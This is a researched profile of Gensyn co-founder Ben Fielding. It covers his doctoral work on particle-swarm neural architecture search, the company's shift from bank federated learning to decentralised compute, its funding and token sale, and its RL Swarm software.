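# Ben Fielding: from doctoral research at Northumbria University to co-founding Gensyn

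## Who is Ben Fielding, and how did he come to found Gensyn?

Ben Fielding is a British machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur. He took his doctorate at Northumbria University, in northern England. In 2020 he and the data scientist Harry Grieve founded Gensyn, a London company that writes software for training and running AI models on computers that belong to different owners. As of December 2026 he is its chief executive, the title Gensyn used for him in the April 2026 press release that was the source for AAP's *Gensyn Launches Delphi, the AI-Powered Information Market*.

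Fielding came to Gensyn from a start-up that helped people keep track of their personal data. Gensyn's first intended customers were banks, and it did not start out selling computing power.

### Training, GPUs and blockchains

A neural network consists of layers of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. In an interview transcribed by Sunny in *Transcribe Epicenter Interview with Gensyn Cofounders*, Fielding compared training to crossing bumpy ground where height represents error. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works out which way is downhill for each parameter (the slope is called the gradient), moves every parameter a little that way, and repeats.

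A large network has billions of parameters and is trained on millions of examples, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Much of it can be done at the same time, which suits a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations at once. People in the field call this processing power "compute", and they mostly rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon or buy their own GPUs.

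A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and update by an agreed procedure, so no single owner controls it. A token is a unit of value on a blockchain, and people can trade it or pay with it. In the December 2025 AAP press release *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, Gensyn presented its own token, the Gensyn token, as the currency of a network to which anyone can contribute compute or models.

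### From databases to data privacy

The fullest account of Fielding's early career is his profile on IQ.wiki, an online encyclopaedia of the blockchain industry. In 2013 he started as a junior database administrator at CDL (Cheshire Datasystems Ltd), where he looked after Oracle databases and Linux servers. He received a BSc in computer science from Northumbria in 2015, then worked briefly as a senior research associate on an industrial project that applied machine learning and computer vision to health and well-being. IQ.wiki is the only source for both jobs and the degree. The CDL job may have been a student placement, since it started two years before he graduated, but the profile gives no end date for it.

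Fielding began his doctorate in 2015, according to Jeff Wilser's CoinDesk profile, *Ben Fielding* (2025). He gave 2019 as the year he finished in *Ben Fielding & Harry Grieve* (2022), an Epicenter podcast interview with both founders. He researched neural architecture search, which uses an algorithm to choose a network's structure, and had far fewer GPUs than he wanted. He also taught undergraduate laboratory classes from 2016 to 2018, according to IQ.wiki.

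He did consultancy on the side. IQ.wiki lists him as a director of Research Analytics, a machine-learning and computer-vision consultancy, from 2017 to early 2020. This is the least certain entry in the timeline, because no second source mentions it and one search of the company register found no matching firm. Research Analytics may have been a trading name or an unregistered business, or the entry may be a mistake. IQ.wiki also lists him as a consultant at Ricochet AI for a few months from late 2019 to early 2020. Unicorner, a start-up newsletter, lists the same role, though both may have copied it from one online profile.

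Fielding's first start-up, Fair Custodian, was incorporated on 8 October 2018, with an office in a technology centre in Gateshead, according to Companies House, the British register of companies. He became a director the next day. The other founders were Jake Cowton, Jay Snee and Saul Gowens, and IQ.wiki lists Fielding as chief executive.

The product was for people who wanted to know which businesses held their data. According to Prolific North's *My Startup*, Fair Custodian offered consumers anonymised email addresses and businesses a support system for the GDPR, the European data-protection law that had taken effect a few months before the company started. It was meant to let consumers see where their details had gone and help businesses show that they handled those details responsibly.

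Fielding told Epicenter that he finished his PhD in 2019, then moved into start-ups and spent a couple of years on Fair Custodian. The official dates leave less time. He was still a doctoral student when the company began, and if IQ.wiki is right that he left in early 2020, he spent a little over a year there. Fair Custodian was dissolved on 1 December 2020, when he had been a director of Gensyn for six months.

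### Meeting Harry Grieve

Fielding met his co-founder, Harry Grieve, at Entrepreneur First, a London programme that backs people before they have a company or even an idea. Fielding was in its 2020 London cohort, LD14. Participants join alone, look for a partner among the others, and receive investment if the pairing works. Grieve told Epicenter that people describe it as a cross between the dating show *Love Island* and the investment show *Shark Tank*.

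According to the programme notes for *Can AI Be Trusted*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The People's AI in a season that Gensyn sponsored, the founders first met in a London warehouse just before the Covid lockdown, which began in Britain in late March 2020. Both men became directors of Gensyn Limited on 13 May 2020, according to Companies House, so they had known each other for a few months at most.

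Grieve studied economics and finance at Aberdeen and worked as an analyst at the fund manager Kames Capital before going to Brown University in the United States, according to his profile on The Org. Sources differ on his degree there. The Org lists a Master of Public Affairs, while Entrepreneur First lists a postgraduate degree in econometrics (the use of statistics to test and measure economic relationships) and quantitative economics. Grieve told Epicenter that he first encountered machine learning while studying econometrics for his master's. A public-affairs degree with a good deal of econometrics would explain both descriptions, but neither source includes that explanation.

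After Brown, he spent three years as director of data research at Cytora, a London firm that applied machine learning to commercial insurance. His team collected data about businesses and their risks, which is sparse, and built models from it. He stayed from the firm's seed round to its Series B, its first and third main funding rounds, so unlike Fielding, he had seen a machine-learning company grow. He had also co-founded a small start-up that recommended skincare products, and had written its software.

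In the Epicenter interview, Grieve described Fielding's side as technical and academic and his own as applied and commercial. Their answers broadly fit that description. Grieve took most of the questions about rival projects and what customers pay for compute, and Fielding took most of those about proofs and gradients. The split wasn't strict, since Grieve also explained how the network would assign jobs, and the two told the venture firm a16z Crypto in 2024 that they kept the team small, with little hierarchy, according to IQ.wiki.

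Fielding and Grieve's job titles have changed at least once. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, named Grieve as CEO when it announced a partnership with Gensyn in the company's early days, but IQ.wiki lists Fielding as CEO from 2020 onwards. The OpenMined announcement is undated, and no public source explains the switch. Wilser was calling Fielding the CEO by April 2025. Entrepreneur First now lists Fielding as CEO and Grieve as chief technology officer, which is a little surprising given how Grieve described their backgrounds.

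### From banks to a market for compute

The partnership with OpenMined concerned money laundering. A criminal who moves money through banks in several countries leaves only part of the trail at each one. The banks could detect more laundering if they pooled their records, but privacy law often forbids that. They had a strong reason to look for a solution, because OpenMined put the fines on banks since the global financial crisis at more than $320 billion.

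Gensyn's answer was federated learning. In the usual form of this method, each bank trains a copy of the same model on its own records, inside its own systems, and sends only the changed parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes from all the banks into one model and sends it back for another round. Each bank ends up with a model that has learned from all the banks' data, without sharing its customers' records. For Fielding, this followed naturally from Fair Custodian. He told Epicenter that he had a strong interest in personal privacy and in "data sovereignty", meaning people's control over data about themselves.

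Several accounts agree on this beginning. Fielding said in a May 2025 podcast, summarised by IQ.wiki, that the first focus was privacy-preserving machine learning for financial institutions, and the notes to The People's AI mention federated learning for "tier-one banks". It is much less clear how far the work got. OpenMined wrote of Gensyn's "deployments" as if they were under way, but in 2022 Grieve told Epicenter only that they had been "trying to do" federated learning with banks. Neither named a bank, and quite possibly no bank ever used the system in its daily work.

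Grieve said they changed their minds when they discovered that getting hold of processors to train the models on at all was "a much bigger problem" than privacy. He did not explain how the bank work led to that discovery, but federated learning requires every participant to train on its own machines, so a hardware shortage would have shown up quickly. The two founders later asked about 150 machine-learning researchers and engineers about the problem, and most said they struggled to get the scale they wanted. Some had filled spare bedrooms with GPUs and fans.

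In the same Epicenter interview, Fielding explained how the founders came to use a blockchain. They wanted a network of other people's machines with no upper limit on its size. If Gensyn had to approve each new supplier, the network could grow only as fast as its staff could approve them, so anyone had to be free to join. But a stranger might take the payment and send back worthless results, so somebody had to check the work. The founders read the research on verifiable computation, the study of how to confirm that a computer did what it was asked. Every scheme they looked at relied at some point on a trusted judge to settle disputes. On a blockchain, a large group could settle them by consensus. Fielding called this a "light bulb moment", and admitted that both founders had until then been sceptical about blockchains and assumed that an ordinary database would do the same job.

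The argument for a blockchain depends heavily on the assumption that no single company will vet suppliers and settle complaints. A company that does this itself, as cloud companies always have, does not need a blockchain. The founders ruled out that approach partly for scale and partly on principle. Grieve said they had bonded over free speech and worries about censorship before they discussed blockchain, and that they wanted a supply of compute that no central body could control or turn off.

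This second change had happened by about the middle of 2021, since Fielding recalled in November 2022 that they had chosen between two blockchain toolkits, Cosmos and Substrate, roughly a year and a half earlier. The move to compute may have come sooner. An older Entrepreneur First page about Gensyn's pitch at Demo Day, where new companies present to investors, describes training spread across "a vast network of machine learning nodes" and mentions neither banks nor blockchain. If the wording dates from the event, the founders had turned to compute before they finished the programme. By the time BusinessCloud reported the company's seed round, Gensyn was a network that connected GPUs and paid their owners in tokens.

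In the market they had in mind in 2022, a customer, called a submitter, would send in a model, the training data and settings such as how long to train. The network would pick a machine at random from those whose owners wanted the job. The machine's owner, called the solver, would train the model and hand over evidence of the work for verifiers to check. Whistleblowers would check the verifiers, with occasional large rewards to make the effort worthwhile. Participants would put down a deposit and lose it if they cheated.

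Gensyn would accept only jobs that used gradients, as nearly all neural networks do, because its method of checking the work relied on them. Older projects such as Golem had offered compute for any purpose. Fielding thought that was a mistake because checking arbitrary computation is extremely hard, and he preferred to do one kind of job well. He hoped Gensyn would become like HTTP, the protocol behind web pages, which people use without knowing it is there.

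Fielding left university to work on data privacy, and the first product he and Grieve tried to sell was privacy software for banks. More recent accounts are simpler. Wilser's profile goes straight from Fielding's shortage of GPUs as a doctoral student in 2015 to decentralised AI, and does not mention the banks. In the 2024 a16z Crypto interview, as IQ.wiki summarises it, the founders had each run into a lack of compute before they met, and formed Gensyn to deal with it. The shortage may well have been on Fielding's mind all along, which would help to explain why the two men changed course so readily.

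## What did his doctoral research at Northumbria show?

Fielding's doctoral research showed that one consumer GPU could design and train a good image classifier in about a day and a half. This was possible because the candidate networks shared trained parameters, so the computer did not have to train each one from scratch. The results were good given the hardware, but a group that included Google researchers had already achieved lower error with the same model of GPU.

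Fielding wrote three papers on his doctoral research with Li Zhang, a computer scientist at Northumbria. The main one is *Evolving Image Classification Architectures with Enhanced Particle Swarm Optimisation* (Fielding and Zhang, 2018), which has 79 citations listed on the university's research portal. A 2019 conference paper extended the method, and a 2020 journal paper applied it to a much larger choice of designs.

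A search found no catalogue record of Fielding's thesis, so its title and exact date are unconfirmed. The 2020 paper credits Zhang with supervision and thanks Northumbria and a West Sussex company called RPPTV for jointly funding an industrial PhD studentship. It doesn't name the student, but Zhang was very probably Fielding's supervisor and RPPTV one of his funders.

### Why architecture search was expensive

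The networks in these papers are convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images at the time. Each layer slides small filters over the picture and produces a stack of new images, called feature maps, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers used to rely on experience and trial and error to decide how many layers to use, how many feature maps each should produce, and where to shrink the picture. In neural architecture search, an algorithm makes these choices. It proposes a design, measures how well it works, and uses the result to pick the next designs.

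Measuring a design's accuracy takes the most computation, because an untrained network does no better than chance and a computer must train it before scoring it. Early methods trained every candidate fully and ranked them by their accuracy on held-back images, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020). In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) cited a search that had taken 450 GPUs three to four days. They pointed out that this was wasteful because the computer trained each network to the end, recorded its accuracy, and threw away all the trained parameters.

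Weight sharing keeps those parameters for other candidates to use. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) at Google had done a version of this in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*. They made each new network by altering an existing one and copied the parameters of any layer whose shape had not changed. Their searches reached 94.1% accuracy on average, while a search without the copying reached 92.2% in the same time. In February 2018, Pham and colleagues went further and had all the candidates in a search share one set of parameters. The survey credits them with first explicitly proposing the idea.

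In their paper, which came out that November, Fielding and Zhang combined weight sharing, an existing technique, with a different search method and a very simple way of storing the parameters.

### How the 2018 method works

Fielding and Zhang called their method Swarm Optimised Block Architecture (SOBA). *Evolving and Ensembling Deep CNN Architectures for Image Classification* (Fielding, Lawrence and Zhang, 2019) describes it step by step.

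Every candidate has the same five blocks in the same order. The first four contain convolutional layers, which produce 64, 128, 256 and 512 feature maps as the picture gets smaller. The fifth contains fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output, and leads to a final layer that picks the class. The search chooses only the number of layers in each block, so a design is a list of five whole numbers, such as [5, 3, 3, 0, 0]. The numbering starts from zero, so the 3 in second place means four convolutional layers.

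The published results cover nine sizes for each block, which gives 9⁵, or 59,049, possible designs. That is a small space by the standards of the field, because Fielding and Zhang had already fixed most of what a human designer would decide. Pham and colleagues, who searched over whole networks, had about 10²⁹ designs to choose from.

To search the space they used particle swarm optimisation, a method that dates from 1995. Each candidate design is a particle, meaning a point in a space with one dimension per block. Every particle also has a velocity, which sets how far and in which direction it moves next. Two equations update them in each round:

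vᵢ(t+1) = w·vᵢ(t) + c₁·r₁·(pᵢ − xᵢ(t)) + c₂·r₂·(g − xᵢ(t))

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t+1)

Here xᵢ(t) is the position of particle i in round t, and vᵢ(t) is its velocity. The position pᵢ is the best that particle i has visited so far, and g is the best that any particle has visited. The inertia weight w controls how much of the old velocity carries over. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull towards pᵢ and g. The random numbers r₁ and r₂, normally between 0 and 1, stop the particles from all moving in the same way.

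Suppose a particle has size 2 for one of its blocks and is not moving. Its own best size for that block is 3, and the swarm's best is 5. If both coefficients are 2 and both random numbers are 0.25, the new velocity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the particle moves to size 4.

In standard particle swarm optimisation, c₁ and c₂ stay constant. "Enhanced" in the 2018 title refers to coefficients that follow cosine curves over the run, which gradually shifts the balance between the two pulls. According to the 2020 paper, particles mostly follow their own best positions early on and the swarm's best later. This gives them time to explore before they gather in one place.

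After each move, the program builds the network that the five numbers describe and fills it with parameters from a shared lookup table. It trains the network briefly, tests it on 5,000 held-back images, and uses the error as the particle's score. It then writes the newly trained parameters back to the table, where the next candidate can use them.

Each entry in the table is labelled with the block's place in the network and its size, both numbered from zero. Entry 1.3, for example, holds the parameters for the second block when it has four layers. With five blocks and nine possible sizes for each, 45 entries cover all 59,049 designs. If forty particles have the same second block, each of them trains it a little further.

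The drawback of sharing is that a candidate's score no longer depends only on its design. Fielding and colleagues published the full table of errors from the end of one search. For the second block, the lowest error was 4.64% with four layers and 59.88% with nine. They interpreted this as performance getting worse further from the best size. But as the swarm settles on one size, the others get less and less training, so some of their errors may be high mainly because few particles used them. For two of the largest blocks, the last recorded error was just over 90%, about what random guessing would give with ten classes.

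### Results on one GPU

Fielding and Zhang tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. Their 2018 system reached an error of 4.78% after 34 hours on a single Nvidia GTX 1080Ti, a consumer graphics card. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, they reported 25.42% after 36 hours. Real and colleagues at Google had used 250 machines in parallel for their 2017 evolution experiments, and their single networks had a higher error on CIFAR-10 (5.4%) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (23.0%).

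The 2019 search used 50 particles over 100 rounds, for a total of 5,000 evaluations. It took about 34 of the project's 36 hours, or roughly 25 seconds per evaluation. That is roughly enough time for one pass through the training images, and according to the 2020 paper, each evaluation consisted of one pass. Training a network properly takes hundreds of passes; Pham and colleagues used 310. At 25 seconds a pass, giving each of the 5,000 candidates 300 passes would have taken the same card about fourteen months.

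By the end of the search, 38 of the 50 particles represented the same design, [5, 3, 3, 0, 0]. This network has six, four, four and one convolutional layers in its first four blocks. After ten more passes of training, it had an error of about 4.6%.

The new idea in 2019 was to combine several of the search's networks into an ensemble, which chooses the class that gets the most votes from its members. Ensembles usually take a lot of computation because each member has to be trained separately, but here the table already held partly trained parameters for every member. Fielding and colleagues took the two best sizes for each block and built all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Each needed about four minutes of extra training, which added about two hours to the search. The ensemble reduced the error to 4.27%, classifying 36 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the swarm's best single network.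 However, every image has to be run through all 32 networks.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the swarm, because neither the 2019 nor the 2020 paper includes a comparison with designs picked at random under the same weight sharing. In a space this small, where the skeleton already rules out most bad choices, random picks might have done fairly well. The 2019 figures also appear to come from a single search. Real and colleagues repeated their 2017 search five times and found a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so small differences between SOBA and its rivals don't mean much.

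### A much larger search in 2020

Fielding submitted the last of the three papers in September 2020, four months after he became a director of Gensyn. In *Evolving Deep DenseBlock Architecture Ensembles for Image Classification*, Fielding and Zhang (2020) replaced the simple blocks with dense ones. In a dense block, each layer adds its feature maps to a shared stack that all later layers can use.

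The search again chose five numbers: the growth rate, which is the number of feature maps each layer adds (1 to 48), and the depths of four blocks (0 to 48 layers each). That gives 48 × 49⁴ = 276,710,448 possible designs. With 50 particles and 100 rounds, as before, the swarm could try at most about one design in 55,000.

Storing parameters by block no longer worked, because the shape of a layer now depended on the growth rate. The researchers tried two replacements. The first stored parameters by each layer's exact position and size, and had an error of 9.72% on CIFAR-10 after about 150 hours on one GPU. The second stored them by size alone, so all layers of the same size shared parameters. It needed a third of the memory and took about 100 hours, but its error was 13.74%. Both error rates are for ensembles.

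These errors are two to three times those of the earlier system, and the computing time is about three to four times as long. The abstract's claim of "great superiority in classification performance over other state-of-the-art methods" is hard to accept. The paper lists three more accurate rivals, though they used far more computing power, and it does not cite Fielding's own results from 2018 and 2019, which were better and required less computation.

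The drop likely has several causes. The swarm tested only a very small fraction of the possible designs, and Fielding and Zhang acknowledge that a small change in design could leave a network with nothing to inherit. They gave the final networks only 30 more passes of training. Many other groups retrain their best network from scratch, which usually lowers the error but takes much longer.

Still, the paper has the best evidence in the series that weight sharing was necessary. The researchers ran the same search with sharing turned off, so that every candidate got one pass of training from scratch. The scores improved at first but soon levelled off. All three versions of the search also favoured a low growth rate, with larger blocks early in the network and smaller ones later. The 2019 winner also has most of its layers near the start, so this pattern may not be an accident of one search.

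### Was hardware the limit?

Fielding told Wilser that when he started his doctorate in 2015, he built a large machine full of early GPUs, which was so noisy that it annoyed his labmates. He pushed it under his desk, where it took up so much room that he had to sit with his legs to one side. Google was working on the same problem with "thousands" of GPUs in a data centre, he said. "I had lots of proposals, but I couldn't run them."

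The part about Google is well supported. Its published searches used hundreds of GPUs at a time, and it ran many of them. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used 450 GPUs for about a week per experiment and repeated each of their methods five times. The desk machine probably did not produce the published results, at least in its original form, because the GTX 1080Ti only went on sale in 2017.

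It is unclear whether the shortage of GPUs explains the gap in results. The table compares single networks on CIFAR-10 except where it mentions an ensemble. A GPU-day is one GPU running for one day.

| Work | Hardware | GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues, 2018 | 450 Nvidia K40s | about 3,150 | 3.34% |
| Pham and colleagues, 2018, whole network | one GTX 1080Ti | 0.32 | 4.23% |
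| Pham and colleagues, 2018, repeated module | one GTX 1080Ti | 0.45 | 3.54% |
| Fielding and Zhang, 2018 | one GTX 1080Ti | 1.4 | 4.78% |
| Fielding and colleagues, 2019, ensemble of 32 | one GTX 1080Ti | 1.5 | 4.27% |
| Fielding and Zhang, 2020, ensemble | one GPU | about 6 | 9.72% |

Set against the 450-GPU search, Fielding's work looks like a bargain. Google used around two thousand times as many GPU-days as SOBA to bring the error down by about one and a half percentage points. (The K40 is an older and slower card, so the real difference in computing power is smaller, though still very large.)

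Fielding's results compare much less well with those of Pham and colleagues, who used the same model of graphics card and published nine months before SOBA. Their search was several times faster, and a single network of theirs, with 4.23% error, slightly beat Fielding's ensemble of 32. When they searched for a small module and repeated it to build the network, the error fell to 3.54%. Blanking out part of each image during training lowered it to 2.89%.

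The comparison somewhat favours Pham and colleagues, because their times cover only the search and not the training of the winning design from scratch afterwards, whereas Fielding's totals include all the training. But even if that final training lasted a full day, the module version would have taken about as long as SOBA and had a clearly lower error. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 one cites Pham and colleagues. SOBA's rivals in the 2019 results table all used about 20 GPUs or more, which made a single card look more unusual than it was.

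On this test, the method and the choice of search space mattered more than the number of GPUs, so a shortage of GPUs does not explain Fielding's higher error. Later work supports this. One recent method that combines a particle swarm with gradient descent reaches about 2.5% error on CIFAR-10 after less than four hours of searching on one GPU.

Fielding's account is still defensible, though. Four of the rival paper's five authors worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and the module idea came from the earlier 450-GPU search. A final run that needs little compute can depend on earlier work that needed a lot. Fielding was also complaining about proposals he could not run, and the papers make that believable. At 34 hours per search, one GPU can test about five ideas a week. The 2020 paper reports averages over five runs of each version, and the ten runs that used weight sharing would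 by themselves have taken a single GPU more than seven weeks.

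## Who has funded Gensyn, and on what terms?

Gensyn has raised about $79 million since 2021. Three-quarters of it came from two rounds led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The rest came from smaller venture funds and a public sale of the Gensyn token in December 2025. Buyers in that sale reportedly paid less than half the price a16z crypto had agreed two months earlier, but by late November 2026 the token was worth about a third of what they paid.

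### The first two rounds

Gensyn first raised outside money in January 2021, in a $1.1 million pre-seed round from 7percent Ventures, according to the company's profile on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that lists Gensyn's token. The founders had been directors of the company for eight months by then. The money was for early research and building a team, according to Indiebuidl, an anonymous research report from December 2025.

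Gensyn then raised a $6.5 million seed round in March 2022. Eden Block, a fund specialising in blockchain companies, led the round, according to Goodwin's *Gensyn complete $6.5 million Series Seed funding round* (2022). Binance names CoinFund as the lead, but Goodwin was Gensyn's law firm on the deal and is much more likely to be right.

### Why a16z crypto invested

Gensyn raised $43 million in its Series A in June 2023, more than five times the total of its first two rounds. CoinFund, Canonical Crypto, Protocol Labs, Eden Block and Maven 11 joined a16z crypto in the round, according to The Block's *Blockchain-based marketplace for compute power Gensyn raises $43 million* (2023). Gensyn planned to spend the money on hiring and speeding up its launch, and did not disclose a valuation. The individual investors included Oriol Vinyals, a pioneer of machine translation, according to Tech.eu's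 *Blockchain-based, AI compute protocol Gensyn raises $43 million in a16z-led round*.

a16z crypto's *Investing in Gensyn* argued that big technology companies had an advantage over start-ups because they had large data centres. This is close to Fielding's complaint about competing with Google as a doctoral student. The firm thought start-ups could get cheap compute from idle gaming PCs, Macs, small data centres and eventually phones. A blockchain would let the owners of these machines trade with customers without a middleman, because its code sets rules in advance that everyone can rely on. The partners had also known Fielding and Grieve for a few years, and thought nobody combined an understanding of AI and crypto better.

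The firm estimated that Gensyn could increase the compute available for machine learning by 10 to 100 times, but did not show how it got those numbers. Idle machines may not suit every job. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) describes them as plausible for fine-tuning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (training an existing model a little further), but not yet for training the largest models from scratch.

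Grieve told Tech.eu that a network of privately owned devices would make compute cheaper by adding to the supply and cutting out the profit margins of companies such as Amazon. Gensyn's early technical outline projected a price of $0.40 an hour for the equivalent of an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre GPU. That was about 80% less than Amazon charged, according to Own Your Mind's *Gensyn*, an anonymous review from spring 2026, but Gensyn had no live market yet in which to test that price.

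In 2023, a16z crypto wrote about Gensyn as a marketplace. The company has since changed how it describes itself. In autumn 2026 its home page, *machines that predict the future*, presented it as a "machine learning research and production lab", though a16z crypto had led another funding round by then.

### The October 2025 round

Gensyn raised $16.7 million in October 2025 at a fully diluted valuation of $1 billion, according to details Fielding gave in The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). The article does not give a purpose for the money.

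A fully diluted valuation is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist. Gensyn has fixed the total supply at 10 billion, so a valuation of $1 billion means $0.10 a token. If the investors bought only tokens, at that price, their $16.7 million paid for 167 million of them, or 1.67% of the supply. The valuation assumes that the other 98% would sell for the same price.

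Gensyn's investors may have bought rights to tokens as well as shares, as venture investors in crypto companies often do. The venture capitalist Tunguz notes that most of these deals are bespoke. Some investors get a warrant, which lets them buy tokens later at a discount. None of the accounts of Gensyn's rounds breaks the investment down into shares and token rights.

### The public token sale

The Gensyn Foundation announced the sale from the Cayman Islands and took bids from 15 to 20 December 2025. It offered 300 million tokens, or 3% of the supply, in an English auction, where the price starts low and rises as bidders compete. Each bidder put in at least $100 in dollar-pegged digital coins and chose a maximum price between $0.0001 and $0.10 per token. The $0.10 limit was the October price, as the Foundation pointed out in its AAP press release, so no member of the public could pay more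 than a16z crypto had.

The auction had 7,412 participants and closed at $0.0473 a token, according to Own Your Mind. The arithmetic is:

10,000,000,000 tokens × $0.0473 = $473 million (fully diluted valuation)

300,000,000 tokens × $0.0473 = $14.19 million (proceeds, if every token sold)

Own Your Mind still lists the amount raised as $16.14 million. Fielding's figures in The Block's 2026 report explain most of the confusion. Bidders committed $16.14 million, and the Foundation kept $11.7 million after refunds. Refunds are normal in an auction like this because some people bid less than the closing price and others get fewer tokens than they asked for.

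That still leaves the Foundation about $2.5 million short of the $14.19 million. It may have sold fewer tokens than it offered, since $11.7 million would buy about 247 million at $0.0473. Or the average price may have been lower, at about $0.039. Binance's count of the tokens in circulation at launch appears to include all 300 million, but this is only weak evidence that they all sold, because the count may follow the original plan. Fielding's totals are more reliable than the closing price, which comes from an anonymous site. The Block's report does not include a closing price.

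### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Gensyn's funding range from about $50 million to over $80 million, partly because they date from different times and partly because they treat the token sale differently. Coinspeaker's *Gensyn Completes $43 Million Series A Funding* (2023) gives the lowest figure, which it calls a valuation, although it is the sum of the first three rounds.

| Published total | Source | How it adds up |
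|---|---|---|
| over $50 million | Coinspeaker, June 2023 | first three rounds: $50.6 million |
| $66.74 million | Own Your Mind, spring 2026 | first three rounds plus $16.14 million in bids; leaves out October 2025 |
| over $78 million | The Block, April 2026 | all four private rounds plus the $11.7 million kept: $79.0 million |
| $80.6 million | Indiebuidl, December 2025 | first three rounds plus the sale's $30 million target |
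| over $80 million | Binance, May 2026 | probably all four private rounds plus $16.14 million in bids: $83.4 million |

The Block's total is the best of these, because it includes the October round and counts only money that the Foundation kept.

### Who gets the tokens, and when they can sell

Tokenomist's *Gensyn AI Tokenomics* lists the shares below. Own Your Mind has the fullest account of the lock-ups, the periods when holders cannot sell.

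| Group | Share | Tokens | When they can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community treasury | 40.4% | 4.04 billion | a fifth at launch, the rest evenly over 36 months |
| Investors | 29.6% | 2.96 billion | nothing for 12 months, then evenly over 24 months |
| Team | 25% | 2.5 billion | same as investors |
| Public sale | 3% | 300 million | at launch, with exceptions |
| Testnet rewards | 2% | 200 million | no lock-up listed |

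The main exception in the public sale was for American buyers, who had to accept a 12-month lock-up. Other buyers could choose the same lock-up in return for 10% more tokens. The testnet rewards went to people who had used the trial version of the network and then bought tokens in the sale. The size of each reward depended mostly on how much the person had taken part in the trial, and partly on how much they bid.

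The supply at launch is consistent with these terms. A fifth of the treasury is 808 million tokens, and adding the public sale and the testnet rewards gives 1.308 billion, exactly the number Binance lists as circulating on the first day. Investors and the team therefore had no tokens to sell then. Binance estimated that only about 10% of the total supply was actually available to trade, with ordinary holders holding 6% and institutions or the project controlling the other 4%.

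### The price since launch

Trading began on 29 April 2026, a week after Gensyn opened its live network. The token reached $0.1034 that day, according to CoinGecko's *Gensyn AI Price*, slightly above the price of the October round. Two days later it was at $0.0357, below the public sale price. It had fallen 17% in the previous 24 hours, while the token of Bittensor, another decentralised AI network, rose 8.5%, according to Yellow's *Gensyn Token Falls 17%* (2026). Yellow found no bad news behind the fall and thought early holders were probably taking profits. The venture funds and staff were not among those sellers, because their tokens were locked up.

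By 25 June the price was about $0.021. CoinGecko's latest figures, from late November 2026, are a price of about $0.0164 and a fully diluted valuation of $163.7 million. That is 65% below the reported public sale price and 84% below the October round. Someone who spent $1,000 in the sale got about 21,100 tokens before any bonus, worth roughly $346 in late November. American buyers could not have sold their tokens at any point between the sale and late November.

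CoinGecko put the tokens in circulation at 1.305 billion in both June and November. Under the published schedule, the treasury should have released about 90 million more each month. CoinGecko may not count these until the Foundation spends them, or its count may be out of date. If those tokens are already on the market, the tokens in circulation are worth more than the $21.4 million CoinGecko lists.

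### Was the distribution fair?

Investors and the team hold 54.6% of all tokens, and about 92% of those outside the treasury. Own Your Mind objects to this and points out that the wider community had direct access to only 5%, through the public sale and testnet rewards. The treasury is meant to fund grants and other programmes that help the network grow. But the Foundation controls it, and core team members would at first make up the elected council that Gensyn plans. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, calls the insiders' share "high but not extreme".

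In the Foundation's press release, Fielding said that holding the sale before the launch "allows us to focus on fair distribution" and to put testnet supporters first. The rules support his claim to a fair extent. The minimum bid was low, the maximum price matched a16z crypto's, and most of the bonus depended on participation rather than wealth. Buyers outside the United States could also sell a year before any insider. But these rules covered only 5% of the supply, so they do not resolve the objection about how much the insiders got.

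The four private rounds raised $67.3 million, and investors have 2.96 billion tokens, or about 2.3 cents per token. If the October investors paid 10 cents, the earlier ones paid about 1.8 cents on average, well under half the reported public price of 4.73 cents. They invested at least two and a half years before the sale, when the risk was much greater, so a lower price is not unfair in itself. At the late November price, their tokens were worth slightly less than they had paid on average. The very first investors probably paid far less than that average, and any shares investors hold in the company would have value too.

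Own Your Mind expects the insiders' lock-up to end around April 2027, a year after the launch. Over the next two years, about 228 million tokens a month would become free to sell. Each month's release would equal about 17% of the tokens CoinGecko counted as circulating in November and be worth about $3.7 million at November's price.

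## What has Gensyn released, and what does Fielding argue in public?

Gensyn has released software that lets separately owned AI models learn from one another, tools for checking what a model computed, and a prediction market called Delphi. The company has not opened the market for compute that Fielding and Grieve described in 2022. Fielding publicly argues that everyone should be able to build AI, and that a shortage of hardware should not restrict AI development to a few large companies.

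### How RL Swarm works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gensyn released RL Swarm in early 2025 so that models on different people's computers could train this way together. Fielding told Wilser that someone could join with a MacBook for an hour, improve everyone else's models, and leave with a better one of their own.

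Gensyn's *RL Swarm* describes the first version, in which every computer ran the same small language model on school maths problems. Each model solved the problem alone, then read and criticised the other models' answers. Finally, it voted for the answer it predicted the majority would choose and wrote a revised answer of its own.

By September 2025 the company had a simpler method, SAPO, which Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) tested in *Sharing is Caring*. Each computer takes a few problems, and its model writes eight answers to each. The computer sends some of the problems, with their solutions and its model's answers, to the other computers as plain text. It then picks a mixture of its own answers and those from other computers, scores them, and adjusts its model as if that model had written them all. The computers don't exchange parameters, so they can use different models and don't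 have to stay synchronized.

Fielding is one of the paper's 15 authors, who appear in alphabetical order under the company's name. He is not among the five marked as primary contributors.

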